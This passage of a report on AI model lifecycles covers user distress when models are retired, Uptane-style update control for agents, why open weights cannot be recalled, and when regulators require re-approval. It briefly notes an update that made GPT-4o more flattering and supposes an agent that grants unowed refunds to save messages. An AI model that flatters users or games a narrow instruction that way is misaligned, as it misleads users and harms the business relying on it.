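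Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, found both motives in 1,482 posts from the nine days around the removal. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it, mostly for work. One person who used it in a creative business called losing it without notice "a huge blow". Posts that described the change as forced on users were also more likely to mention rights, and Lai concluded that the removal of choice helped turn private complaints into a collective protest. But the posts came from only 381 accounts, all writing in English under a protest hashtag, so the percentages do not describe ChatGPT's users in general. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) placed just under 10% of about 57,000 classifiable posts in a category for user rights and AI governance.

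### Harm to people attached to an agent

Users had reacted strongly to an earlier change in 2023, when Replika, an AI companion app, removed erotic roleplay. About half of the app's users were in what they considered a romantic relationship with their companion, according to *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), which treated the removal as a natural experiment. After the change, many users felt that their companion had become someone else. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a comparison of Reddit posts about this change and the switch to GPT-5. Both caused a backlash, but Replika users expressed more sadness and signs of poor mental health. When researchers asked Replika users how they would feel about various losses, they expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology, and to mourn only a pet more.

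*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 changes or shutdowns on 19 platforms, including ChatGPT, between February 2023 and May 2026. For each one, the researchers measured signs of distress in daily Reddit posts before and after, using other communities to account for background trends. Expressions of anxiety, stress, suicidal thoughts and grief rose immediately. On several measures, the rise was larger when the change cut off more of the user's relationship with the AI or when the company offered less help with the transition, such as data export or temporary access to the old version.

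This evidence comes from groups of posts, not diagnoses of individuals, and distressed people may have posted more. Except for shutdowns and complete losses of access, Do and colleagues included a change only if users had visibly reacted badly to it, so the selection favors harmful cases. The results therefore do not show how often an ordinary update causes distress, but they help identify which changes need more care.

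A safety measure can cause distress too. After a 14-year-old user's suicide and the legal pressure that followed, Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would bar people under 18 from open-ended chat by late November. Some of these users were very distressed by the loss. Advance notice may help. In an experiment cited by Do and colleagues, people who had been warned that an AI interaction would end felt less loss than those for whom it ended suddenly, especially if they were strongly attached. A company that has to withdraw a dangerous version at once cannot give much warning, but it can still explain the change, let people save their conversations and direct them to human help.

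### Uptane's two arrangements for fleet owners

A car rental company or an army may want to decide for itself which software its vehicles run. Uptane's deployment advice describes two ways to do this. In both, the manufacturer's Image repository still establishes which software is genuine.

In the first, the fleet owner runs the only Director repository, so the owner alone chooses among the genuine versions. But an attacker who breaks into that Director can order combinations of genuine software that do not work together.

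In the second arrangement, the manufacturer and the fleet owner each run a Director, and a fully verifying ECU installs an update only if both Directors have ordered it. An attacker has to break into both to order a bad combination. But if the two parties disagree, nothing gets installed, so they need a separate way to reach agreement.

For agents, the model's provider takes the manufacturer's place and the retailer is the fleet owner:

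| Situation | Retailer's Director decides alone | Both Directors must agree |
|---|---|---|
| The provider releases a safety fix | The retailer can test it first, or ignore it | The provider can propose it, but the retailer can refuse |
| The retailer wants to return to an older model | It can, while the provider still lists that model as genuine | It needs the provider's consent |
| The provider wants to move everyone to a new model | It cannot do so by itself | It cannot do so by itself |
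| A thief steals the retailer's Director keys | The thief can order bad combinations of genuine parts | The thief can only block updates |

Pinning resembles the first arrangement because the business chooses from a list that the provider maintains. Google's redirection fits neither arrangement because Google changed the model without the customer's agreement.

When the two Directors disagree, a car keeps running the software it already has, but a rented model runs on the provider's servers and can stay on the old version only while the provider keeps serving it. The provider can stop at any time, and signatures cannot prevent that. The retailer needs either a contract that sets a minimum notice period and rules out redirection, or its own copy of the weights.

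The first arrangement, with an exception for emergencies, is probably better for most businesses. The retailer would decide when to adopt ordinary updates, but the provider could withdraw a version with a serious security flaw after a short, agreed warning. The second arrangement suits cases where a wrong combination could injure someone, because delay is then better than letting either side decide alone.

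Uptane also allows a manufacturer to negotiate with a third party, such as a mechanic or the car's owner. The Director proposes a set of updates, and the third party accepts it or proposes another, for up to a fixed number of rounds. ChatGPT's users had no comparable process in August 2025 and had to protest publicly instead.

Uptane's designers have not settled how governments should send orders to cars. An agency might need to send new traffic rules to every car that crosses a border, or reroute cars during a flood. The designers ask whether such orders should come from one central server or through each manufacturer, and whether a driver could pull over before an order takes effect. An order to disable an AI agent would raise the same timing problem if the agent were halfway through a payment.

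### Why nobody can recall open weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up the power to retire it. Anyone who has downloaded the files can run them on a machine with no connection to the developer, copy them, pass them on, or retrain them, which can remove safety behavior the developer trained into the model. The developer can delete its download page, change the license for later copies, or revoke its signature on the files, but revoking the signature stops only people whose software checks it.

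In April 2024, a team at Microsoft published the weights of its WizardLM-2 models and withdrew them soon afterward because it had skipped a required test for toxic output. People who had already downloaded the files uploaded copies elsewhere.

The retailer benefits from running a model with public weights, because nobody can force it onto a new version or switch off the old one. But nobody will repair the model for it either. If researchers find a serious flaw in the weights, the retailer has to learn of it, obtain or train a corrected version, and release that itself. A developer that might need to recall a model therefore has to finish its most important tests before publishing the weights, because it cannot withdraw them afterwards.

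### When an update needs fresh approval

Regulators face a problem similar to the one testers face. If every small change needed a new approval, repairs would take months, but without any new approvals, a product could gradually become something nobody had approved.

UN Regulation 156 governs vehicle software updates in the European Union, Japan and other places that apply it. A manufacturer must first have its process for managing updates certified. For each update, it must then assess and record whether the change affects a system that the authorities tested when they approved the vehicle, or adds or alters a function. If the update affects an approved system, the manufacturer must return to the approval authority, which can extend the existing approval or require a new one. An identification number, the RXSWIN, shows which approved software a vehicle has.

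These rules are still changing. GlobalAutoRegs, a service that tracks vehicle rules, reports that the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted amendments by 42 votes to none in November 2025. Its *UN R156* (2025) describes them as an update to the provisions on identification numbers. Its *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations* (2026) summarizes a further plan to add clauses on software updates to 13 regulations, including those on braking and steering. The plan would let manufacturers apply for separate approvals for the software of cars already on the road. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the responsible working party carried the plan over to its next session, so it was still pending in late 2026. Officials are also still working out how updates affect existing approvals, as part of a February 2026 action plan listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *Software Updates Workshops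 (GRVA-WS-SU) reports to GRVA*.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of medical devices obtain approval for some changes in advance. Normally, a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness requires a new submission. Under a 2022 law, the manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and their benefits and risks. Changes that follow the authorized plan need no further submission. The FDA finalized its guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. A plan might cover prompt edits that pass a specified test and don't change the device's purpose. A plan to "improve the prompt when necessary" would probably be too vague.

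The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2025, and lets the European Commission enforce them from August 2, 2026. Under the Commission's guidelines, a business that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties, as a rule of thumb, only if its retraining used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A prompt edit involves no training, so it would not trigger those duties.

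Developers of the most capable models can also sign a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Signatories must update their risk report to the EU's AI Office when something materially undermines their reasons for considering the risks acceptable. Examples include further training, access to new tools and more computing power for each answer. If a developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before release. A prompt edit could qualify if, for instance, it removed an instruction that the report had counted as a safeguard.

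The laboratories' own frameworks concentrate on catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, covers new frontier models, smaller updates that bring an unexpectedly large gain in ability, and major changes in how the company offers a model, such as releasing its weights. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to require a full reassessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of accumulated improvements from further training and similar methods. The February 2026 version relies more on risk reports published every three to six months.

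| Rule | What counts as a significant change | Would a system-prompt edit count? |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 156 | One that affects an approved vehicle system | Yes, if the prompt influenced such a system |
| FDA | One that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless an authorized plan covers it | Often, if the prompt shapes medical results |
| EU guidelines for businesses that modify a model | Retraining with more than a third of the original computing power | No |
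| EU code of practice | One that materially undermines the case that risks are acceptable | Rarely |
| Laboratories' frameworks | A large gain in dangerous abilities, or a major change in access | Almost never |

Most of the incidents that embarrassed AI companies would not have triggered a reassessment under the last three rules. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 made the model more flattering, not more capable, and Grok's prompt changes required no training. The vehicle and medical rules are closer to what agent operators need because they depend on a change's effects instead of its size or cost. Applying such a rule to agents requires at least a quick test of every edit.

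The retailer could run a short, fixed set of tests on every change. It would require the full suite and new signatures from both approval groups whenever those tests showed a difference beyond chance, and always when the change dealt with refunds, permissions or customers' data. Release 42's instruction to use few messages mentions none of these, but an agent could save messages by granting a refund without asking for the receipt. The short set would therefore need to include cases where customers ask for refunds they are not owed.
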